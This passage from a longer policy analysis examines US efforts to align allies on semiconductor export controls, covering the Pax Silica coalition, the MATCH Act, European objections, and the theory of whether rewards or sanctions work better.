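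The Pax Silica declaration comes closest to an export control commitment in a sentence on cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology, which lets each member keep its own policy. It contains no list of controlled goods and no promise to refuse sales that another member has refused. Even the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose rules are weak, has shared lists and requires members to report their refusals.

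In January 2026, Helberg said that partners, including those in the Gulf, would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will ‘trust but verify’ in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The declaration contains no such standards. He may have been referring to separate deals, since the UAE accepted strict conditions, such as removing Huawei equipment, when it negotiated with Washington for chips.

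### Money announced and money committed

Members have heard about large sums, but little of the money is firmly committed.

| Offer | Announced | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in American aid | No confirmed total |
| Investment consortium | Investors managing up to $1 trillion | No confirmed contributions |
| Cargo-checking system, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million | No confirmed award |
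| Data centres in Kazakhstan | $10 billion and 100,000 chips | Framework agreements signed, construction begun |
| Industrial zone in the Philippines | 4,000 acres of land | Still a proposal in November |

On 23 March, Helberg said that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium with partners such as SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. The participants manage assets worth $1 trillion in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), but they have not promised to spend that sum on Pax Silica projects.

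Three days later the State Department described the American share more cautiously, saying in its official statement that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money (quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*). By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

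At least some of the fund comes from money that the CHIPS Act had already set aside for international work. Even if the department spends the full $250 million, that is about $10 million for each of the other 24 members, less than ASML alone sells in China in a day. The department also hopes to attract private investment, which could increase the fund's effect, but the fund could not compensate a supplier country for lost exports.

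The most detailed offer is the cargo project, described in the U.S. Department of State's call for applications, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026). Customs agencies would give an AI system the data that importers and carriers already file, such as cargo manifests. The system would search the data for anomalies and compare x-ray images and photographs of the goods with what the shipper had declared. Shippers whose goods passed could join a register of trusted companies, and customs officers in participating countries would send these companies' cargo through a "Fast Lane". A cryptographically signed log would record each shipment's movements from the freight depot to the destination port.

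Such a log could help officials notice chips that leave their declared route, but it would be much less useful for detecting a buyer who resells the chips after they arrive.

After the Panama pilot, the State Department wants to extend the system to both signatories and countries it hopes to recruit. If a country can get faster customs clearance without joining, the offer adds nothing to M, the value of benefits that only members receive. Only American organisations could apply for the funding, and the department wants other funders to take over after the pilot. It describes the whole $50 million as "pending availability of funds", while the government's grants website listed the project's total funding as $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm an award, though it notes that one may exist.

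The largest project on the list is commercial. In June 2026, the month Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, its AI ministry and a Kazakh telecoms company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to build at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, and RUSI reports that construction is under way. Membership may have helped, given the timing, but Kazakhstan was already buying American chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and it had to wait for an American export licence before launching the first.

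### Members still need licences

Easier access to chips is the most valuable benefit the United States could offer an importing country for joining. So far, American licensing decisions have not depended on membership. The UAE negotiated its licence-free access separately, and Helberg pointed to a bilateral "AI Acceleration Partnership" with the UAE in June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

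Singapore, a founding member, fared worse. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for AI chips going there, as it does for Malaysia, which had joined China's AI cooperation body, WAICO, instead of Pax Silica. A Singaporean official could reasonably doubt that a year of membership had achieved much.

Helberg has also promised joint tenders for ports, railways and highways, and has promoted the American AI Exports Program, according to New India Abroad. But buyers can use the programme without belonging to Pax Silica.

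### An unpopular hub in the Philippines

The planned zone in the Philippines would cover about 16 square kilometres, and the American plans for the country include AI data centres. Helberg discussed the zone as a "forward-deployed industrial base" in a podcast interview listed on Poddtoppen.

Many Filipinos oppose the project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August and that tens of thousands of people joined demonstrations in November. A trade minister may see such a project as a benefit of membership while the people who live near it think it harms them. If the opposition is strong enough, accepting the offer could hurt a government politically. Training or easier chip licences would probably provoke less resistance, because they do not require land.

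### A letter telling governments to choose

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which governments could sign without joining Pax Silica. Japan's foreign ministry describes it as a shared understanding on promoting innovation and cooperation (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2026). MLex reports that the signatories favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

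In August, Reuters learned that the State Department had drafted a letter to warn all 35 countries that it would exclude them from the American-led coalition if they also joined China's (*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, 2026). The draft did not name China. Officials wrote in it that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in Stanciuc, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, 2026), and they called signing the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

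This was a new demand, since the declaration puts no limits on joining other groups. Kazakhstan had prompted it by signing the Pax Silica declaration in late June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. The country also has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, which gives Washington a reason to keep it in the group.

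It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change first, and the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No recipient is known to have replied publicly. China responded to the news by arguing that making countries choose sides would hold back progress and serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

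Kazakhstan does not appear to have been penalized for joining both groups. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described signals from Washington that dual membership might not be possible, but Kazakhstan still belonged to both in late October. In *Kazakhstan's deputy PM*, published on 5 December, Madiyev (2026), the minister who signed the Pax Silica declaration, describes an October visit to Astana by Nvidia's chief executive and an invitation to the G20 summit in Miami.

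The State Department had also undercut its own message. Two days before news of the letter broke, it had opened applications for the Panama project, whose priority countries included Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Vietnam, all members of WAICO.

Exclusion was a weak threat in any case, because a country that left Pax Silica could get most of its benefits elsewhere. Kazakhstan has far more to fear from losing American chip licences. But refusing those licences would also hurt Nvidia and Firebird, and might push Kazakhstan's minerals towards China.

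### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed another declaration, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. They are the seven founders and the three countries that joined in January and February.

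The signatories proposed five working groups on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They also adopted common definitions. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), "sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The declaration does not impose tariffs, ban any trade or create treaty obligations, so any concrete measures will depend on later decisions.

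A shared definition could be the first step towards a control list, but this one is so broad that it could apply to almost anything in a chip factory. Licensing officers need to know which chips and machines a rule covers, so the working group on technology security would have to agree on products and technical thresholds, as experts do in Vienna for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The ten did not include the Netherlands, which dominates lithography, Taiwan, which dominates advanced chipmaking, or any government that joined Pax Silica in June. Their absence does not show that they refused to sign, because the ten signed at a "Founders Retreat" to which the State Department may not have invited later members.

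China's state media attacked the declaration anyway. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security, and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" is an exaggeration, because the declaration stops no shipments, though the signatories do want to prevent unauthorised technology transfers. The charge of exclusivity fits the August letter better than it fits the group, which took in ten new members in one month.

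### Did countries join because so little was at stake?

Pax Silica probably owes much of its growth to asking little of its members. A government that signed the founding declaration gave up no sales and had no new rules to enforce, so C in the participation condition was close to zero. The text does not name China, which should have kept R, the expected cost of retaliation, low too. With both low, hoping for investment or wanting to please Washington could be reason enough to sign. Barrett's theory predicts this kind of agreement.

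Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. He still considers it better placed than the alternatives. A loose group gives officials from many countries a reason to meet, and some of them could later agree on stricter rules.

Another explanation is that countries expected large benefits and would have accepted real obligations to get them. India's change of position after the Diffusion Rule and Kazakhstan's need for chips make this plausible. The number of signatures cannot show which explanation is right, because many countries would have signed in either case. The lack of new members between August and October, after the letter became public, cannot show it either, because governments may have been put off by the prospect of tougher demands or may have been waiting for another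 summit.

Membership would look more meaningful if members tightened their export rules after joining and similar countries outside did not. Japan and the Netherlands have controlled chipmaking tools since 2023, so those controls are not an effect of Pax Silica. It would also help to know whether American officials approve chip licences faster for members.

Singapore could provide a clearer test. The United States could offer to lift the November 2026 licence requirement if Singapore checked re-exports more strictly and monitored who rents its data centres. If Singapore accepted, at least one Pax Silica member would have taken on a burdensome obligation in return for a benefit it could lose.

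## Do rewards work better than sanctions?

Threats cost less than rewards when they work, and research on sanctions suggests that allies give in to threats more readily than adversaries do. But a failed threat is expensive, and an ally that gives in may enforce the new rules half-heartedly. Penalties are probably most useful against the last few holdouts, once most supplier countries have joined the regime.

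The United States may soon test this. The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools and apply American law to the tools of any country that missed it. The Netherlands is trying to stop the bill.

### What a promise costs and what a threat costs

The American economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise is costly when it succeeds and a threat is costly when it fails. A government that promises aid has to pay if the other side complies, while one that threatens a trade ban has to impose it, and lose trade itself, only if the other side refuses.

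Suppose a regime's founders want five supplier countries to join. They could promise each country a benefit that costs the founders 3 units, or threaten each country with a penalty that costs the founders 4 units to impose.

| Countries that join | Cost of the promise | Cost of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

Threatening penalties costs the founders less than offering rewards if they expect three or more countries to give in. If rewarding a country costs r and penalizing one costs k, the threat costs less whenever the share of countries that join is above k/(r + k), which is 4/7 here. The difference grows over time, because members collect their benefits every year, while a threat that everyone obeys costs nothing as long as they believe it.

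Governments are more likely to believe a threat of sanctions when more countries have already joined. At the start, the founders would lose 20 by punishing all five countries, and few governments would expect them to do that. When only one holdout is left, they would lose only 4 by punishing it. President Truman faced many holdouts in 1952, when the Battle Act required him to cut off aid to several NATO allies at once, and he used its exceptions instead.

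The political scientist David Baldwin took Schelling's point further in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). A government doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds, so it is tempted to threaten more than it would want to carry out, but it has to limit its promises to rewards it can provide. Baldwin also argued that a country that receives a reward becomes more willing to cooperate on other matters, while a country under threat becomes anxious and resists.

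Baldwin argues that what counts as a reward depends on what the other side expected beforehand. An offer to keep selling chips is a reward to a country that expected to lose its supply, but a threat to one that expected to go on buying as before. His article is theoretical and has no data on how often either method works.

### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known count of how often sanctions work. Its third edition (2007), written with Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes since the First World War and rates 34% of them as at least partly successful. Countries friendly to the one imposing sanctions gave in more often than hostile ones.

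In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier edition, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes. In his view, force had settled 18 of the 40, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since Pape excluded trade disputes, and a dispute over chip exports is closer to those than to an attempt to stop a war.

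Both counts are also biased in the other direction, because they list only imposed sanctions and so leave out many of the successes, where the threat alone worked. TIES, a later database, therefore includes threats that did not lead to sanctions, and lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. In a 2003 study of American threats over trade, workers' rights and the environment, the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that the United States won larger concessions in those disputes than in the ones where it imposed sanctions.

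Researchers have collected much less data on how often rewards work, so there is no success rate to compare with the 34% for sanctions. A comparison has to rest mostly on theory and individual cases.

### Why allies give in, and why rewards are hard to arrange

Drezner's book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why friends concede more than adversaries do. A country that expects many future conflicts with the sender, the country imposing sanctions, worries that conceding now will weaken its position next time and mark it as easy to push around. An ally expects fewer such conflicts, so it mainly weighs the immediate costs. But the sender is eager to punish an adversary and reluctant to hurt a friend, which it does only when the friend would lose much more than the sender would. The paradox is that governments therefore use sanctions most against adversaries, where sanctions achieve the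 least.

Drezner contrasts the two Koreas. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power reactor and put the wider relationship in doubt, and South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976. North Korea did not give in to the prospect of sanctions in the early 1990s, and froze its plutonium programme in 1994 only in return for promises of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

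The North Korean deal also illustrates Drezner's argument in *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999) that rewards are hard to arrange between governments. Each side fears that the other will take what it wants and then stop cooperating, and no court can enforce the bargain. Congress was slow to fund the oil, nobody finished the reactors, and the deal collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme. Drezner expects rewards to be practical mainly between democracies or inside an international regime, where governments can check on each other and expect to keep dealing. Between other governments, he expects rewards to follow a threat. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all democracies, so this obstacle should be lower for them than for most countries.

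The high success rate of threats against allies may not mean that such threats work better in general, because governments may threaten allies only when they expect to win. Most of the cases also involve a different kind of demand. South Korea had to give up a plant of its own, whereas countries joining a chip regime would have to help restrict a third country that is often a major customer.

### Recruiting allies for an embargo

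Lisa Martin studied this second kind of demand in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which compares how far other countries joined the leading country in 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. They cooperated more when the leading country bore high costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Martin argues that leaders usually have to push or pay reluctant partners. Bearing visible costs helps because it convinces partners that the leader will not drop the sanctions and take back the trade.

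In one of Martin's case studies, the European Community banned imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Italy and Ireland dropped out when the ban came up for renewal in May. Martin credits the Community itself with keeping the other members in, because Britain could offer concessions in a separate dispute over the Community's budget in return for support on Argentina. Britain could offer this reward because the same governments were already negotiating the budget.

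Another of her cases is the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. President Reagan had lifted a ban on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so he was asking European firms to give up their contracts while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviets. Allied ministers can now object to Nvidia's sales to China on the same grounds.

Martin's statistics cannot fully separate cause from effect. An institution may call for sanctions only when most of its members already want them, so its support may be as much a result of their agreement as a cause of it. But her finding about costs fits the chip controls of 2022, when the United States restricted its own toolmakers before its allies restricted theirs.

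### How the foreign direct product rule works

Supplier countries have most to fear from the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control goods that never touch American soil. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in China. Under the rule, its lawyers have to answer four questions:

1. Does the machine come directly from American software or technology, or from a plant whose main equipment does?
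2. Does the rule list machines of this type?
3. Does the rule cover the destination or the buyer?
4. Is the company exporting from a country with an exemption?

If the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the fourth is no, the company needs an American licence, even though no American takes part in the sale. If it ships without one, it risks fines and prosecution. The United States can also put the company on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American parts and software.

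The rule can work very fast, and it did not need the Taiwanese government's agreement to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before.

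In February 2022 the bureau applied the rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries. Its companies complained that they would need American licences while Japanese and European competitors would not. The government announced its own controls within days, and Washington agreed in early March to add South Korea to the list. The exemption mattered, but South Korea was easy to persuade because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and took only a small share of South Korean exports.

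The December 2024 version covers chipmaking tools bound for China. A single chip inside a machine can be enough to make the answer to the first question yes, since nearly every chip factory uses American equipment. The bureau exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, because it considered their own controls equivalent. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption.

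The exemption rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for controls they had already adopted in 2023, so it cannot have caused those controls. It was also a reward only in a narrow sense. Companies in the exempt countries had needed no American licence for most of these sales before the rule, so in Baldwin's terms the bureau threatened every country and then withdrew the threat for some.

### What the MATCH Act would do

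The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would set a timetable for that threat. As soon as it became law, American diplomats would ask every allied country that makes critical chipmaking equipment to adopt two sets of controls. One would block sales of this equipment to anyone in China, and the other would block the sale or repair of almost any tool for the most advanced Chinese chip factories.

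In June, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, proposed a milder version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

| | As introduced, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
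| Equipment covered | Minimum list in the bill, including all immersion lithography machines | Officials decide after consulting allies |
| Sales | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Repairs and servicing | Denied | Licence required |
| Incentives for allies | Briefing to Congress after 90 days | Report to Congress after 120 days |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

The June text calls for officials to assess "any additional incentives needed" to persuade allies. Neither version funds such incentives or specifies what they might be.

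At the deadline, officials would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls or list those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to equipment from the listed countries. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly or restrict the American components inside them. The June text also lets it remove existing exemptions, such as those of December 2024. A machine would fall under American jurisdiction if it contained even a trace of controlled American content, or a single chip that was probably designed or made with American technology.

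Both versions of the bill exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere. The exemption would protect the plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC for as long as their owners kept them, which gives South Korea and Taiwan some reason to prefer the bill to the yearly permits they now depend on.

If a country adopted the controls after the deadline, officials "may" lift the American ones. If the country later weakened its rules, officials would have 60 days to tell Congress and "shall" reimpose the American controls. The June version adds that lax licensing counts as weakening. Officials would therefore have to reimpose the controls but would not have to lift them, so an ally cannot be sure that matching the controls late would free its companies from the American ones.

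Another gap in the June wording is that the American ban on sales would apply only to countries on the list, while the licence requirement for servicing has no such limit. Read literally, the wording could require a Dutch company to get an American licence to repair its machines because Japan had missed the deadline, even if the Netherlands had met it.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. The Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that by mid-July senators planned to include the Act in their version of the defence bill, alongside two other bills on AI chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Republican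 chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support in early December.

On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included a MATCH Act, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters). Earlier that day, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) quoted Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who thought the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the new year.

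Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official, told Reuters that the December text was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. If the final law keeps the 240-day deadline and the president signs it at the end of December, allies would have until late August 2027.

### The case for a deadline

The sponsors say that American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their competitors. In a statement, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, calls the current controls a patchwork that Beijing gets around with front companies, and says that it "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He is right that the rules are unequal, since Japan and the Netherlands never copied all the American controls. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would gain if Tokyo Electron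 had to follow the same rules.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer argues that China desperately needs foreign tools to build its own chip industry (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted by Manufacturing Dive, credits controls on these tools with keeping the United States ahead in AI computing power.

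The bill's supporters and opponents disagree less about using diplomacy than about whether it can succeed without a deadline. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and co-sponsor, says the bill reinforces the use of diplomacy. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, likewise argue that Washington has to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from the Chinese military. A fixed date could help American negotiators by letting them tell allies that Congress had left them no choice. It would also limit how long Chinese factories had to stockpile machines while governments talked.

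Congress may not need to pass a new law to restrict repairs. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied servicing is helping China develop its own immersion lithography machines, and that existing US rules offer a response. One rule forbids anyone from servicing a controlled item they know was exported or used illegally. Clarifying this rule would strain alliances less than a general deadline, but the rule would apply only where officials could point to a violation.

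### Dutch, German and EU objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. In an interview with Politico, its foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries' law "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), his priority was removing the bill from the defence legislation, and ten members of parliament wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach.

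Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position when EU trade ministers met on 30 November. Germany has its own companies to protect, because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines and Trumpf makes the lasers. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European firms disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). After the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU says it shares the American security goal.

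Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that nothing leaks through them. That may be true of the machines Europe already controls, but the American complaint is about machines that Europe lets its companies sell, like the ones used to make Huawei's AI chips. Better enforcement would not settle this disagreement about what belongs on the control list.

European leaders then escalated the dispute. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him in Paris, said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure (Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs*). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce the law (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Both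 articles appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has reason to highlight such disputes, but the statements come from Reuters reports.

Sjoerdsma arranged two days of talks in Washington for the week when the House might vote on the Match Act. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports that Sjoerdsma cut short a trade visit to the Gulf to get there. So far, the bill's threat has produced Dutch lobbying but no public sign of new Dutch controls. This is only weak evidence that the threat does not work, because a government that fights a bill before it passes may still give in once it is law.

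### Would the threat make joining worthwhile?

The participation condition suggests the MATCH Act would work differently from an ordinary penalty. In the earlier hypothetical example, the first supplier needed another 2.5 to join.

Suppose that the United States will block the same sales if the supplier stays out. Joining then no longer costs the supplier any profits, but it no longer adds to its security either, because the target loses the goods in both cases. Compliance and retaliation still cost the supplier 1 each, so it needs 2 to join, only slightly less than before. Some governments might even prefer to let the United States impose the controls, so that they could tell China they had no choice.

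A government would join mainly to keep control of its export decisions. It could then license sales case by case, protect its companies' secrets from American officials, and have a say in future changes. The Dutch clearly value this control, and it may be enough to persuade them. But it is awkward for a minister to defend sovereignty by adopting rules that another country's legislature has demanded.

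The United States has a strong hold on ASML, whose San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its lithography machines, and it may not matter to American officials whether allies join as long as the machines stop reaching China. The June amendment names deep ultraviolet light sources among the components that officials should consider controlling. But without allied cooperation, American officials would have to police sales from Dutch ports without the help of Dutch customs, and possibly against Dutch instructions. Since 1996, the EU has also had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. If the EU added the MATCH Act to it, ASML would have to break either American or EU law. European governments similarly resisted American sanctions in the pipeline dispute of 1982, and the Reagan administration lifted them within five months.

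### Speed, durability and American parts

Penalties usually work faster than rewards. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei four months after the US rule changed. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023, about nine and a half months after the American controls they were meant to complement, and the Dutch controls took effect in September, after about eleven months. Either MATCH deadline would have required both sets of controls sooner. Rewards can also be quick if they need only a signature, as a licence exception does, but compensation or joint research would need several parliaments to approve funding.

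ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an American administration can now change chip controls at will. It says a law would make them almost immutable, which is an overstatement because the bill expires after five years. But a law would assure allies that Washington will not reopen sales to China soon after persuading them to stop. According to McGuire, the defence bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Martin's findings suggest that such a sacrifice should make partners more willing to cooperate.

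Enforcement also depends on whether an ally supports the controls. Licensing officers who believe in a control look for evasion, while those who resent it can approve doubtful sales and lose paperwork. The June amendment treats lax licensing as a breach, but to detect it, American officials would need to know how another government handles individual applications. A country that joined for a reward also has something to lose by cheating, but it may do only the minimum needed to keep receiving the money.

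The Dutch case only partly supports Baldwin's claim that resentment spreads to other issues. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma as mainly irritated after talks in Washington in June. That same week, the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration, though *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) noted that the tension over the MATCH Act remained. The dispute did not keep the Dutch out of a group that required little of them, but it might still make them less willing to accept a binding commitment.

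The foreign direct product rule also becomes less effective the more it is used. It works because foreign companies rely on American technology, and each new use gives them another reason to find alternatives. American controls on satellites had a similar effect. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions and required its permission to launch any that contained American parts. A French manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and several of them were launched on Chinese rockets from 2007. The company dropped the line a few years later, after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some components. Congress allowed looser rules for most commercial satellites in 2013.

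American technology would be harder to remove from chipmaking tools. Under the MATCH Act's test, one chip designed with American software could bring a whole machine under US control, and few companies outside the US supply such software. Toolmakers could not escape the rule within a few years, but they might over a decade or two, particularly if European and Japanese governments paid for alternatives. Rewards have the opposite effect, because companies in member countries would have more reason to use American parts if they could buy them without a licence.

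### Rewards first, penalties later

Rewards and sanctions can support each other. In the earlier example of three suppliers, paying each the 5 that the last one needed would cost 15. If the founders instead gave every member a benefit of 2.5 and threatened every outsider with a loss of 2.5, all three would join and the founders would pay only 7.5. The threat would also remove most of the advantage of holding out, because the last country to join would get no more than the first.

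The calculation assumes the threat does not change anyone's view of the regime. If resentment at the threat reduced the political appeal of joining by 1, the benefit and the threat together would be worth only 4 to the third supplier, and it would stay out. Founders could limit this resentment by making the threat privately, so a minister could give way without appearing to. They could also announce the penalty years in advance, as the chemical weapons treaty did with its ban on sales to non-members.

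The order of rewards and sanctions matters because a threat of sanctions becomes more believable as membership grows. A small group of suppliers could start with benefits that only members share, such as protection against backfilling and permits for their factories in China. Once most suppliers had joined, they would all have a commercial reason to support penalizing a holdout that was taking their business. The penalty would then come from a group of governments instead of from Washington alone, which would answer part of the Dutch objection.

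The MATCH Act reverses this order by starting with the penalty. It targets the Netherlands and Japan, which have done the most to match American controls, as well as countries that have done less. Congress could still improve the act by changing "may" to "shall" in the clause that lifts the American controls, which would guarantee relief to countries that comply. It could also give officials money to act on their report about incentives, for instance by compensating toolmakers for servicing contracts they had to end.

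The balance between rewards and sanctions is different for importing countries because there are so many of them. A reward that costs little for one country could become expensive for 50, while threatening all of them costs the United States almost nothing. In its rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might downgrade the status of countries that tolerate evasion in the American export control system and put the companies involved on the Entity List. Most importing countries could do little in return. But a government that gives in to this pressure still has to find inspectors to check data centres and re-exports, and a threat provides no money to hire them.

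## How many countries should be let in, and how should they decide?

The benefit of joining a regime depends on who else belongs and who writes the rules. A Dutch minister, for example, would want to know whether Japan and Taiwan were members, and whether the United States could add items to the control list on its own. The United States began approaching allies about a new regime in July 2022 (Fortnam, 2022, *New export control regime requirements*), but governments have still not created one.

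### Proposals for a fifth regime

Experts often call the idea a "fifth regime" because four already cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional military goods. Casey distinguishes three ways governments have coordinated export controls.

| Type | Members | Purpose | How members decide | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally open | Any country that meets set criteria, as in Wassenaar | Limit dangerous goods without naming a target | Consensus | Published rules |
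| Restricted | Chosen partners, as in CoCom | Often to deny goods to named countries | Consensus in CoCom | Informal committee |
| Ad hoc | Whichever countries the task needs, as in the 2022 controls on Russia | One specific aim | Talks between governments | Matching national rules |

None of the three has involved legally binding international commitments, so presidents have not asked Congress to approve them.

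In the trade journal WorldECR (2022), three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University proposed a new group with restricted membership. Its members would be "techno-democracies", though Wolf and Weinstein leave open which ones. Members would first write down the controls they had adopted against Russia, then agree on a charter, then quickly align their rules on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. To join, a country would need laws allowing it to control goods outside the existing lists and to target particular countries. In return, members would remove most export control obstacles to trade with one another, and their exports would be exempt from most American extraterritorial rules.

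Other proposals differ on how many countries to include. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis draws on the talks that created Wassenaar and recommends a small group of countries that make the technology. Another CSIS analysis, by Sujai Shivakumar and colleagues, calls for a coalition broader than Wassenaar. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) names six members for a "CoCom 2.0".

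| Proposal | Members | Purpose | How members decide | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Core group of advanced democracies | Control what the four regimes cannot | Jointly, with no voting rule given | Charter, applied through national laws |
| Lewis | A few producers with shared political principles | Respond to China's trade practices and technology theft | Political agreement, without CoCom's veto | Not binding |
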